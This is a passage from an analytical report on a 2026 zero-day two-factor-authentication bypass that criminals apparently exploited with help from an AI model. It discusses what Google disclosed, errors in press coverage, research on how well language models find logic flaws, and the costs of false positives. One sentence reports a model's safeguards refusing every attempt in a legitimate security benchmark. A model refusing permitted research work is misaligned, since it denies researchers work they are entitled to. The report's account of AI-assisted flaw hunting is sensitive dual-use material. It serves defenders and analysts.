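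No such confirmation exists for logic errors, and Anthropic acknowledges that it therefore has no near-perfect way to check the model's reports of them. It still says Mythos Preview can "reliably distinguish" what code is meant to do from what it does. Anthropic's example is that the model can recognise that a login function is meant to admit only authorised users, even when the code contains a way around it.

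The account lists several kinds of logic error that the model found in web applications. Some let a stranger obtain administrator privileges, and others let a stranger log in without knowing the password or two-factor authentication code. These would be more serious than the flaw Google disclosed a month later, which required valid credentials.

They may also have been easier to recognise. Nobody means to let strangers log in as administrator, so anyone who reproduces such a bypass on a test copy can be confident it is an error. A narrower exception, such as one that skips the second-factor code on a familiar computer, might be deliberate. The list therefore does not show how well the model judges intent when the intended rule is unclear.

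Outsiders could check very little of this in April. The makers had not yet patched any of the web application flaws, so Anthropic gave no details. It published cryptographic hashes for three unpatched flaws in cryptography libraries and an unpatched logic error in the Linux kernel, but none for the login bypasses. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a document that lets readers confirm later that the document has not changed. Anthropic said only that the number of web logic errors was large and did not report how many of the model's claims about them had proved wrong.

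The account's one figure from human review is that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they examined. That is encouraging, but it measures agreement about severity across the model's reports generally, so it cannot be used as a false positive rate for logic errors.

Within weeks, the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the model on hacking puzzles and simulated attacks with several stages. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute found it better at hacking than earlier models, though it could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The results supported Anthropic's broader claim of a large advance, but the institute did not test the specific claim about logic errors.

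### What a reader could have believed in April 2026

By April 2026, it was safe to believe that language models could find serious memory errors in well-tested software, and that they could find some login and access-control errors by reading source code. Semgrep's researchers had confirmed by hand login and access-control errors found by models that were then about a year old, and the company had little business reason to exaggerate the models' success.

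It was much less certain how reliably the newest models did this. Anthropic's account suggested a great improvement, and the steep rise in scores on other hacking tests made that plausible. But no independent researcher had published a count of correct and false reports for a current model on login logic in full-sized applications. The false positive rate had probably fallen well below Semgrep's 86%, but it was unclear how far.

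Even the old rate might have been good enough for a criminal, who needs only one working flaw and can test each report on a private copy of the software. Claude Code's entire search of Semgrep's 11 applications had cost $114. A maintainer, by contrast, has a serious problem with nine false reports for every real one, because each takes time to check and ignoring them is risky.

It was therefore reasonable in April 2026 to expect that criminals would eventually use a model to find a flaw in a login system. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet identified any attackers that it believed had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

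## May 2026: what Google disclosed about the flaw and what it withheld

Google disclosed the first such case on 11 May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave it three paragraphs and two figures in a long report that also covered malware, propaganda and the resale of access to AI services. Most of what the public knows about the flaw comes from the third paragraph, which is short and full of jargon, and which several news outlets misread.

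### A bypass of the second login step

Google classified the flaw as a 2FA bypass, a way into an account without the second proof of identity. The fault was in the administration tool's own code, and nothing in Google's disclosure suggests that the criminals could calculate or steal the one-time codes. Attackers often bypass 2FA without any flaw in the product, for example by tricking a user into reading out a code or persuading a phone company to transfer the user's number to them.

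Google did not say where the tool failed to require the second factor. It could have been on the main login page or on a less visible route to a full session.

### Valid credentials came first

Google wrote that the exploit "requires valid user credentials in the first place". The tool still rejected wrong passwords.

It is unclear from Google's phrase whose account the attacker needed. An administrator's password would have given the attacker access to the whole tool. Some products also let the administrator create accounts with fewer rights, and an intruder who used one would normally have only those rights. Google did not say whether the exploit worked on every type of account.

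News coverage often left out the password requirement. The Associated Press story *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) does not mention it, and neither does *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, say Google researchers*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times. A reader of either could easily conclude that the flaw let anyone log in. The requirement is mentioned by The Hacker News, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, and *First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*, an alert from Uganda's computer emergency response team (CERT.UG).

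Google did not say how many passwords the criminals had or how they expected to get more. They would not have needed a new method to get more. In November 2026, Google wrote that attackers who used AI tools in their intrusions still relied on compromised credentials and unpatched systems, but worked faster and on a larger scale (quoted in Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

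### Neither memory corruption nor bad input handling

Google contrasted the flaw with two "common implementation errors". One is memory corruption, in which a program writes where it should not, such as past the end of a block of memory. The other is improper input sanitization, as in SQL injection. In both cases the developer usually intended the right thing but wrote code that failed to do it.

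The flaw in the administration tool was a logic error, which Google called a "high-level semantic logic flaw". "Semantic" refers to what the code means, and "high-level" means that the error was in the tool's policy on who may log in, not in its handling of individual bytes.

The flaw that Google described gave an attacker only a login. Corrupting a program's memory, by contrast, can sometimes let an attacker run commands of their choice immediately. Any harm after the login would have come from the attacker misusing the tool's ordinary features, such as adding accounts or editing databases.

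### A trust assumption in the code

Google said the flaw arose because "the developer hardcoded a trust assumption", but did not say what the tool trusted. Every login system has to trust something, such as a session it issued earlier, a device it has seen before, or a message from another part of the same product. This becomes a flaw when an attacker can qualify for that trust without being the person or thing the developer had in mind.

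Because the assumption was in the code, an administrator would not normally have been able to see it or switch it off from the settings page. Someone could turn on 2FA, log in, be asked for a code as usual, and reasonably believe that the account was fully protected.

The term is easy to confuse with a hardcoded password, a different and well-known weakness in which the maker leaves a fixed master password in the product. Anyone who learns it can use it on every copy. The criminals in this case needed the password to a real account on the server they wanted to enter.

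Google did not suggest that the developer had acted in bad faith. It called the cause an assumption, which implies a mistake, rather than a backdoor, a secret entrance built on purpose. It did not say when the developer wrote the code or whether the assumption was true at the time.

### Exceptions that contradicted the tool's own rule

Google gave one more detail when it wrote that a language model can compare a tool's "2FA enforcement logic with the contradictions of its hardcoded exceptions". The sentence describes what models can do in general, but it comes directly after the account of the flaw and plainly refers to it. Help Net Security also read it that way, and reported that the trust assumption contradicted the application's enforcement of authentication.

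So the tool had code that required a second factor, with at least one exception. That makes the flaw different from one where the developers forgot to build the second step, or built it and never connected it to the login page.

The program could run the code for both the 2FA rule and its exception without an error, but the exception contradicted the rule's purpose. If 2FA is meant to stop people who have only a password, an exception that those people can use defeats it.

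An exception can be deliberate, so Google had to judge what the developer intended before calling this one a mistake. Google published no evidence for that judgement, such as a passage from the tool's manual. The best public support is that the maker agreed to change the code, since CyberScoop reported that the flaw already had a patch.

Google used the plural, "exceptions", so there may have been more than one. The word could equally be loose phrasing in a general sentence.

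### What Google kept back

Google left out most of the details that a technical advisory would normally include:

- Google did not name the tool or its maker. It said only that the tool was popular, open-source and web-based.
- It gave no CVE number and did not say whether the flaw had one.
- It did not list the affected versions or identify the version with the fix.
- It did not describe the exception: who or what the tool trusted, and when it stopped asking for the second proof.
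- It did not explain how it had come upon the exploit. The report credits a "proactive counter discovery" and adds nothing to that phrase.
- It would not date the discovery. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it was "recent", according to The Straits Times.
- It named neither the criminals nor the AI model. It said that the model was probably not its own Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and O'Brien reported that it had no evidence of a link to a hostile government.

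Google's report does not explain these omissions. One likely reason is that naming the tool would have led other attackers to the patch, and so to the flaw. Attackers can act on such information quickly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a different flaw that an AI research agent found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

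Because Google did not name the tool, Uganda's response team could warn administrators about a serious flaw but could not tell them which product to update. Its alert described the affected software only as an open-source administration tool, "Vendor Unspecified".

Google has not explained how it found the exploit, which makes it harder to judge the strength of the evidence about AI's role. Records of any conversations the criminals had with a model could show who or what first noticed the flaw, but investigators who had only the finished script would have to infer this. Google has not said whether it had such records or only the script.

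### No confirmation by December 2026

Neither Google nor any vendor had publicly confirmed the tool's identity, a CVE number or the affected versions by early December 2026, although Google had published further research on AI and hacking in September and November.

The flaw may well have a CVE entry that nobody outside the companies involved can recognise. CVE records have no standard label for flaws found with AI, as Help Net Security noted in its article on Google's September research, so an entry for this one need not mention AI or criminals. The list is also growing fast, gaining 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. An entry that resembles Google's description could belong to another flaw of the same kind.

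### Errors in the coverage

The most common mistake is to place the flaw in the Python script. Google wrote that it had identified "a zero-day vulnerability implemented in a Python script", which is confusing because a script can implement an exploit but not a flaw in someone else's product. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* accordingly put the bug in the script, as did Greenberg in *Google Identifies AI-weaponised Zero-Day Vulnerability*. CyberScoop wrote that the defect affected a script.

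The flaw was in the administration tool, and the script was the criminals' program for exploiting it. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* describes both correctly. The rest of Google's account supports this reading, since the script it describes had detailed help menus and a severity score, which make sense in a program written for attackers to run. Confusing the script with the tool could also lead readers to think that the tool was written in Python, but Google did not say what language the tool's developers used.

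Google recognised that the model had hallucinated the severity score. The tool's maker did not yet know of the flaw, so there was no published CVSS score for the model to copy. Google did not repeat the number or offer a score of its own. Uganda's response team rated the severity "High" in its own alert.

Some web pages include details that Google never gave. rootshell's *AI-Generated Zero-Day 2FA Bypass Threatens Open-Source Sysadmin Tools* (2026) supplies a CVE number, a product name, affected versions, a severity score and a day-by-day timeline. The page contradicts itself. It names the product while stating that the vendor had chosen not to disclose the name, and it gives two dates for Google's disclosure, neither of which is 11 May. It also describes victims and financial losses, although Google told the Associated Press that it had disrupted the operation before any damage occurred.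 An administrator who relies on such a page and does not find the named product may wrongly decide that there is nothing to update.

Some coverage also misstated who created the flaw. Mint's *Google intercepts a massive cyberattack powered by first-ever AI-generated zero-day exploit* states that hackers used AI to develop the vulnerability. The tool's developer created the vulnerability, and the criminals developed a way to exploit it. The phrase "AI-generated zero-day" encourages this error because people use "zero-day" for both the flaw and the exploit. Landymore's *Google Alarmed by Formidable AI-Powered Zero-Day Cyberattack* places the flaw in Google's software, but it was in another organisation's product.

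SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case of its kind. Google said only that it was the first time its own researchers had identified a zero-day exploit they believed someone had developed with AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thought there were probably others already.

It is less clear whether the criminals ever used the exploit. Google's summary refers to an attacker "using" it, then states that the attacker "planned to use it" for mass exploitation and that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". The Straits Times reported more firmly that the maker had fixed the flaw before the hackers could deploy the exploit. SiliconANGLE reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with successful use, which seems to conflict with its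 own headline calling the exploit "working". Google's report, as it stood in June, does not mention such errors, and SiliconANGLE gave no source for them.

### How sure Google was that AI found the flaw

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a model may do only one of them. Google described the model's part differently in different places.

| Where the statement appears | What Google credited to AI |
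|---|---|
| Summary at the start of the report | Developing the exploit |
| Heading above the account of the case | Discovering the zero-day and turning it into a weapon |
| Main text | Supporting both discovery and weaponisation |
| Caption of a figure | Identifying and exploiting the flaw |
| Appendix | Research that included identifying the 2FA bypass |
| CyberScoop's article of the same day | A meaningful role throughout, with discovery still undetermined |

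Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short post announcing the report, says only that AI helped develop the exploit, the most cautious of these claims.

The main text is the most carefully worded. In it, Google stated "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization of this vulnerability". "Support" could mean that the model picked out the faulty exception from the source code, that it explained an unfamiliar file to a person who then noticed the exception, or that it confirmed a suspicion the person already had.

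Read this way, the main text is compatible with CyberScoop's report that the group had yet to determine whether AI had discovered the flaw. Google could be confident that a model had helped without knowing whether the model or a person had found the flaw. The heading and the caption are harder to reconcile with CyberScoop's report, because they credit the discovery, without qualification, to criminals using AI.

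Journalists handled the ambiguity differently. O'Brien wrote that Google had found evidence that the hackers used a language model to discover the vulnerability. Axios wrote both that the criminals identified the bug and then used AI-assisted code to exploit it, and that the model "appeared to identify" the trust assumption.

Most of the evidence Google published concerns who wrote the script. Google cited features typical of AI-written code, such as long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and the invented severity score. A person who found the flaw unaided and then asked a model to write the exploit could have ended up with much the same file, so the script's style is good evidence that a model helped write it but weak evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also argued that models are good at finding this kind of error, which makes it plausible that one found this flaw but does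 not show that one did. Google may have had further evidence that it did not publish.

SecurityWeek, Mint and Greenberg all quoted Google as having high confidence that the actor "likely leveraged" an AI model. By June, the sentence on Google's page read "the actor leveraged", without "likely". The word was almost certainly in the text Google first released, since three outlets are unlikely to have added it by accident.

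The timing of the removal is less certain. The Hacker News worked from a copy that Google had shared with it, and other outlets may have had advance copies too. If so, Google could have removed the word before publication. But Mint attributed the quotation to the blog post itself, which suggests that Google deleted the word after the post went online. In June, the page still had its original date and carried no correction note.

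Deleting "likely" makes the claim somewhat stronger. "High confidence" normally describes the strength of the evidence, while "likely" describes the probability of the event. Google therefore first claimed strong evidence for a conclusion it called only probable, and later stated the conclusion outright. It has not explained the deletion. It may have learned more, or an editor may have found the double qualification clumsy. Both versions use the word "support", so Google does not claim in either that a model found the flaw by itself.

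### What the bypass was worth to an attacker

Google did not say how many servers were at risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the password requirement limits the flaw and what makes the flaw valuable.

Suppose that 10,000 installations of an administration tool are reachable from the internet, and an attacker has working passwords for 300 of them. The owners of 200 of those 300 have not turned on 2FA.

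| Installations | Number | Open without the flaw? | Open with the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no password | 9,700 | No | No |
| Attacker has a password, 2FA off | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker has a password, 2FA on | 100 | No | Yes |

The flaw lets the attacker into 100 more installations. The attacker could already log in to the 200 without 2FA, and the other 9,700 remain inaccessible because the tool still requires a password the attacker does not have. A flaw that needed no password could have given the attacker access to all 10,000.

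The flaw lets the attacker into N × p × t more installations, where N is the number of installations, p is the share for which the attacker has a working password, and t is the share of those that use 2FA. In the example, this is 10,000 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 100. The formula assumes that the exploit works every time and that nobody has installed the patch. If the criminals' script did contain errors, as SiliconANGLE reported, the real gain would have been smaller.

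The formula implies that the flaw helps an attacker more when more owners follow security advice and use 2FA. If 270 of the 300 installations use 2FA instead of 100, the attacker can enter only 30 without the flaw and all 300 with it. In the original example, the flaw raises the total only from 200 to 300.

The flaw would also make old stolen passwords useful again. A criminal may have collected many valid passwords that are of little use without the second factor. A bypass makes them all usable at once, because the criminal no longer has to trick each user into revealing a code.

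The 100 extra installations are only 1% of the total, but an administration tool controls a whole server, while a stolen login to most websites would open one customer's account. If each of the 100 servers hosted websites for 40 customers, the flaw would expose 4,000 sites, including those of customers whose own passwords had never leaked.

Criminals can also profit from a small number of victims, because one business's payment could cover the cost of many failed attempts. Hultquist told the Associated Press that criminals race to steal data for extortion, or to launch ransomware, before defenders stop them. The 100 owners in the example had done what security guidance recommends, so they would have had little reason to think that a leaked password alone could open their servers, and might have been slower to change it.

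## After the disclosure: does Google's explanation hold?

Google disclosed the flaw and explained why a language model would be good at finding it. The explanation is three sentences and a figure comparing language models with other ways of discovering flaws, and the text gives no success rates. Researchers have since tested models on logic errors in several ways. The results broadly support Google where the code contradicts itself, but models still often fail when they have to work out for themselves what rule the code should follow.

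### The argument

Google Threat Intelligence Group reasoned in four steps:

1. Fuzzers look for crashes, and static analysis looks for unchecked data reaching a sensitive operation, or "sink".
2. This flaw showed neither, because the login code ran normally.
3. A language model can infer from code what the developer intended.
4. A model that has inferred the intention can notice a hardcoded exception that contradicts it.

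The claims about fuzzers and static analysis follow from how those tools work, but those about language models need evidence. Google made the claims about models with varying confidence. It wrote that leading models "excel at identifying" such flaws, but also that their "increasing ability" to reason about context "can allow" them to find dormant errors.

Google also described attackers who gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws to steer it towards logic flaws it might otherwise not prioritise. So a model may be able to recognise a logic error but not look for one unless directed to.

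ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* presented Google's general claim about reading a developer's intent as a finding about the criminals' model.

### Features that help a model

The tool was open source, so a model could read the login code. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, measured how much this helps. They had six AI agents look for real logic flaws in running applications, with and without the source code. The agents succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without the source and 18.1% with it. All six did better with the source, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

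The code also contained the 2FA rule, so a model did not have to guess whether the developers wanted a second factor. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, said that models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, and that login and access-control flaws often appear as inconsistencies. For example, one part of an application may lack an access check that similar parts have.

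The contradiction may have been visible in a small amount of text. Google's phrase "hardcoded static anomalies" suggests that a model could detect the exception by reading the code, without running it. The contradiction would be easiest to find if the rule and the exception were in the same file, but Google did not say how far apart they were.

TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a similar contradiction, which Anthropic found when it used its model Claude to analyse 25 open-source projects. One setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, but another, meant only to delay that check, turned it off. The software accepted both settings together without a warning, and the problem went undetected for 21 years. Each setting looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to see the problem.

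Finally, a suspected 2FA bypass is easy to confirm, because the login either requires the second factor or doesn't. Other logic errors can be harder to judge. Yang and colleagues attributed 14% of their agents' failures to misjudged results. In one case, the model MiniMax M2.5 treated a web server's "success" code as proof that its attack had worked, although the page displayed a message that access was unauthorised.

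### Rules spread across a large system

Google acknowledged that leading models "struggle to navigate complex enterprise authorization logic". Authorisation in a large organisation's software can involve many separate rules.

Suppose a product has eight roles, 50 kinds of record and four actions (view, create, change and delete). That makes 8 × 50 × 4 = 1,600 permissions to get right, before any exceptions for particular departments or for staff covering a colleague's job. Some of the correct settings may be written only in a contract or known only to a manager. A 2FA rule can be much simpler, such as requiring a second factor from everyone who has turned 2FA on.

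The checks may also be in different places. One service might verify a user's permission and pass the request to another service, which carries it out without checking again. This is safe only if the request cannot reach the second service any other way. A model cannot determine this by reading only one of the services.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. One function set how long libvirt waited for a reply. Every line of it was correct, but it lacked the check that comparable functions used to refuse users with read-only access. Those users could therefore change the setting and disrupt the service. To recognise the flaw, a reviewer had to know that libvirt treated this as a change that read-only users should not make.

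Application size also seems to matter when models write code. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reported on 28 applications that the security company Theori built with AI agents and then scanned. Flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions made up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large content management system. These figures suggest that models have trouble applying one access rule consistently across hundreds of entry points, but they are shares of all findings in code that models wrote and do not measure how well models find flaws.

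Some relevant facts are not in the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compared Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings with later ones for 27 flaws. The model had rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating. It had misjudged who could exploit one of the others, a real flaw in a product called Temporal Server. That flaw turned out to be low severity because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

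### What tests since May have found

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The research group found a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was harder to determine because leading models already scored close to the maximum on existing tests of that skill.

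Epoch AI also found that the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if organisations had spent as much on searching with them.

Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited open-source program for transferring data, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, other AI tools had already helped clear two or three hundred bugs from curl. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, thought the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but said that AI tools were considerably better than traditional code analysers at finding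 security flaws. His comparison supports Google's general claim about models, although neither Stenberg nor Epoch AI separated logic errors from other flaws.

#### Access control in large projects

Armillotta and colleagues tested models specifically on rules about access and disclosure. They chose 35 C or C++ projects, each with one known flaw. Twenty of the flaws were in access control, and the other 15 exposed information the program should have protected. The researchers ran each setup three times and counted a flaw as found if at least one run correctly located and explained it.

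Their own system, Antaeus, first ranks a project's functions by how relevant they seem to security. It then gives the model the surrounding code and a summary of who uses the software, what it protects and where its trust boundaries are. Finally, it discards reported flaws that recur across similar code, since these probably reflect the project's normal practice.

| Setup | Known flaws found, out of 35 | False positives per run |
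|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, reading one function at a time | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent | 5 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent, with the ranked functions | 13 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.8 as an agent | 7 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8 as an agent, with the ranked functions | 9 | 598 |
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 1,732 |
| Antaeus with GPT-5.4 | 14 | 3,606 |

An agent running GPT-5.4 without Antaeus found none. Removing the project summary from Antaeus reduced the number it found with Opus 4.7 from 20 to 11. The models could often recognise a broken rule when given the right context, but were poor at assembling that context themselves.

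Antaeus produced about 87 false positives for every known flaw it found. That ratio is a worst case, because the researchers counted every report as false unless it matched the known flaw, and some of those reports may have described real flaws that nobody had recorded.

#### Business logic in running applications

Yang and colleagues set a harder task, in which the agent had to demonstrate a flaw on a running application. They collected 132 business-logic flaws made public between January 2025 and March 2026 and changed names and other identifying details so that a model could not simply recall a published report. A hidden monitor recorded whether the agent had achieved the forbidden result, such as obtaining another user's access token.

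Each agent attempted each flaw twice, once with the source code and once without, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts. Together, the six agents solved 63 of the 132 flaws.

Agents most often failed because they did not work out which actions each user should be barred from. This accounted for 35% of failures overall and 59% of those by Opus 4.8. In the code-hosting program Gitea, for example, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain a release that its owner had not published. An agent running GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but did not identify that the release was unpublished or that the collaborator should not have it.

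Giving the agents more time did little to help. The researchers chose ten unsolved flaws, added newer models, and allowed up to an hour and $50 per attempt. Only eight of 160 scheduled attempts succeeded. One agent spent $27.62 pursuing theories about password resets, sessions and two-factor authentication, but the product's flaw was something else.

On a selection of 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8% when the researchers restored the product names. The criminals in Google's case knew which tool they were studying, so the test with names is closer to their situation. But some of the improvement probably came from models remembering published flaws, which wouldn't have helped with the administration tool because its flaw had not been published.

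#### Rules given and rules inferred

On 2 December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) presented a test that separated finding the rule code should follow from finding where the code breaks it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the test used 21 known logic bugs from SQLite and three other open-source projects, which handle images and compressed data. In "blind" trials, the model Claude Mythos 5 received only the source code, while in "informed" trials it also received the rule that the bug broke.

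A bug counted as found if the model produced an input that made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. The researchers compared four methods and ran each three times per bug.

| Method | Bugs found blind, out of 21 | Bugs found when informed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
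| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution analyzes a program using unknowns in place of actual values to determine which inputs lead down each path. In the informed trial, the model found the 13 bugs by reading the code, so symbolic execution contributed little.

These results fit Google's argument well. Reading the code worked, while fuzzing mostly failed even with a language model's help. When the model was given the rule, it found almost every violation. A 2FA bypass in a tool that already enforces 2FA is closer to those trials, because the code contains much of the rule, although no one tells the model which rule to check.

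Newer models also did better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory could explain part of the rise, since recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing the code. But among the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

The same method also turned up new flaws. One, in a security component for chips called Caliptra, could have let a chip run unverified firmware. Like the 2FA bypass, it was a way around a required check.

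### Google's stated limit in late 2026

The limit probably still holds, but Google's phrase "authorization logic" does not describe it very precisely. In Yang and colleagues' test, agents' success rate was 9 percentage points higher on authorisation flaws than on the rest. All six agents solved a flaw in Keycloak, login-management software, that let users gain privileges they should not have had. Success was 12 points lower for flaws that depended on a sequence of steps or on messages between systems. No agent solved any flaw that required interpreting the context of a request or a piece of data.

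The difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out a rule from scattered evidence, whether or not the rule concerns permissions. Similarly, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers identified forming a hypothesis from source code alone as a continuing challenge.

The newest models may be considerably better at finding authorisation flaws than the ones Yang and colleagues scored. The researchers tried to include GPT-6 Astra, but its safeguards made it refuse all 20 attempts, so they could not measure its ability. Mythos 5.2 scored 15 out of 21, far more than earlier models, but that test used software without the layers of roles and services that Google had in mind. Models in late 2026 would probably find more authorisation flaws than the models Google described in May, but still miss many in large systems.

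### Objections to the explanation

This single case is weak evidence for Google's explanation, which came after the fact. Google learned of the flaw because criminals had found it, and Google had no comparable record of failed searches. Much stronger evidence comes from testing the explanation's prediction that models should find rule violations that fuzzers miss. Anthropic's comparison supported that prediction, as code review found 11 bugs and fuzzing found none.

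Google has made conflicting statements about how the flaw was discovered, so it is also unclear whether AI found it. If a person found it, the case would provide no evidence for Google's account of what models can do, though that account could still be correct.

Static analysis can detect more than Google's contrast suggests. Someone who knows a project well can write custom rules for it. For example, a rule that flags places where the login code treats a particular user or address differently could catch some hardcoded exceptions. But the rule's author has to anticipate the type of exception, and a person still has to decide which exceptions are legitimate. Armillotta and colleagues note that writing project-specific rules by hand takes expertise and does not scale to many projects.

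A language model can also supply the rule for an older tool to test, which lets a fuzzer look for more than crashes. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model writes assumptions about a program into the code as checks. A fuzzer then tries to produce an input that breaks one of them. On two sets of bugs, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more than leading AI agents did. One set came from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which did not test for logins that wrongly succeed, so the gain may not carry over to 2FA bypasses.

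Skilled human reviewers find logic errors too. Epoch AI reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw. AI may therefore mainly change the cost and speed of finding flaws. Armillotta and colleagues estimated that running Antaeus with Opus 4.7 cost about $27 in model use for each flaw found, not counting the time people would need to check its reports.

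This objection is largely right, and it changes what Google's explanation implies. An experienced reviewer could have found a contradiction between a 2FA rule and its exception, but few criminal groups have one with the time to read every popular administration tool. A model makes it practical to search many tools for the few that contain a flaw.

### What false positives cost

A cheap search is less useful when more of its reports are wrong. In an invented example, a program contains 1,000 security checks, five of which are faulty. A model reviews them all, catches four of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 20 of the others, so 20 of its 24 reports are wrong.

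| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty checks | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct checks | 20 | 975 | 995 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Only four of the model's 24 reports were right, about 17%, even though it found 80% of the faulty checks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the correct ones. Most reports were wrong because correct checks vastly outnumber faulty ones. If a better-written program had only one faulty check and the model found it, the same 20 false reports would mean that only one report in 21 was correct.

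Suppose each report takes half an hour to test. An attacker can stop at the first one that works. If the reports are in random order, that will be the fifth on average, because the four real flaws divide the 20 false reports into five groups averaging four each. The attacker will therefore spend an average of two and a half hours testing.

A maintainer who wants to fix all the flaws has to test all 24 reports, which takes 12 hours. The maintainer must also decide what the product is supposed to do in each case and avoid breaking it for existing users. Even then, one faulty check remains, and an attacker using another model might find it.

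Different models find different flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reported on a test by the security firm Echo, in which three models examined the same three software packages. The models agreed on only one of the 121 potential flaws, and 100 came from a single model. They also disagreed about whether behaviour was intended, with one model rating an issue as critical and another classifying it as documented behaviour, not a bug. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may have been ordinary variation between runs.

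False-positive rates vary widely with the method and with how much checking comes before a report. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 Mythos Preview findings by late May, and 1,726 of them (91%) were real. However, Help Net Security noted that the reviewed findings were probably not a random selection, and another 21,119 candidates had received no outside review. By then, maintainers had merged only 97 fixes.

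The people who run the model can do more of this work. Stöckli said that GitHub's researchers check every report themselves, filter out most minor problems and include a working demonstration, and that 95% of the flaws they report get fixed. This shifts much of the sorting from maintainers to GitHub's staff, but the maintainers still have to agree on a fix.

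## The fix: unnamed patches and preventing the same error

The vendor of the administration tool had fixed the flaw by the time it became public. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw responsibly, and CyberScoop and SiliconANGLE reported that a patch existed. Neither outlet gave the patch's date or described what it changed. The vendor may have removed the exception to the 2FA rule, or kept it and added a check that the user qualified for it. Removing the exception is safer, but it can lock out people who relied on it legitimately.

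### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to write a patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the usual period of secrecy as 90 days or until a patch is available. The time limit presses makers to fix flaws they might otherwise leave unrepaired for as long as the finder kept quiet.

People who find a flaw often name the product once a patch is out, even if they hold back the technical details. Anthropic did this with wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, which had a flaw that could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Software makers can do the same. PaperCut, which sells print management software, publishes full documentation of a flaw only when it is confident that doing so no longer puts customers at immediate risk, but one of its bulletins still briefly described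 two weaknesses in its login and told customers which version to install.

Google withheld the product's name as well. Withholding the name helps keep other attackers from knowing which tool to study, but it also leaves administrators unable to tell whether they were exposed or have installed the fix. It doesn't stop the criminals who planned the campaign, because they already knew which tool to attack. Google said it had disrupted their activity, but copies of an exploit can remain after a campaign ends.

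The tool's maker may have published an ordinary security notice that didn't mention Google or the criminals, in which case users who followed the project's announcements would have known to update. Or it may have fixed the flaw quietly, releasing the change among routine ones without marking it as a security repair. Outsiders can't tell which it did unless they know the project's name.

### How quickly attackers moved on PaperCut

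In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's software. One was an access-control error in the web management interface that let them bypass the login and change settings. Combined with the second flaw, it let them run programs on the server. This attack required no password, whereas exploiting the flaw Google disclosed did.

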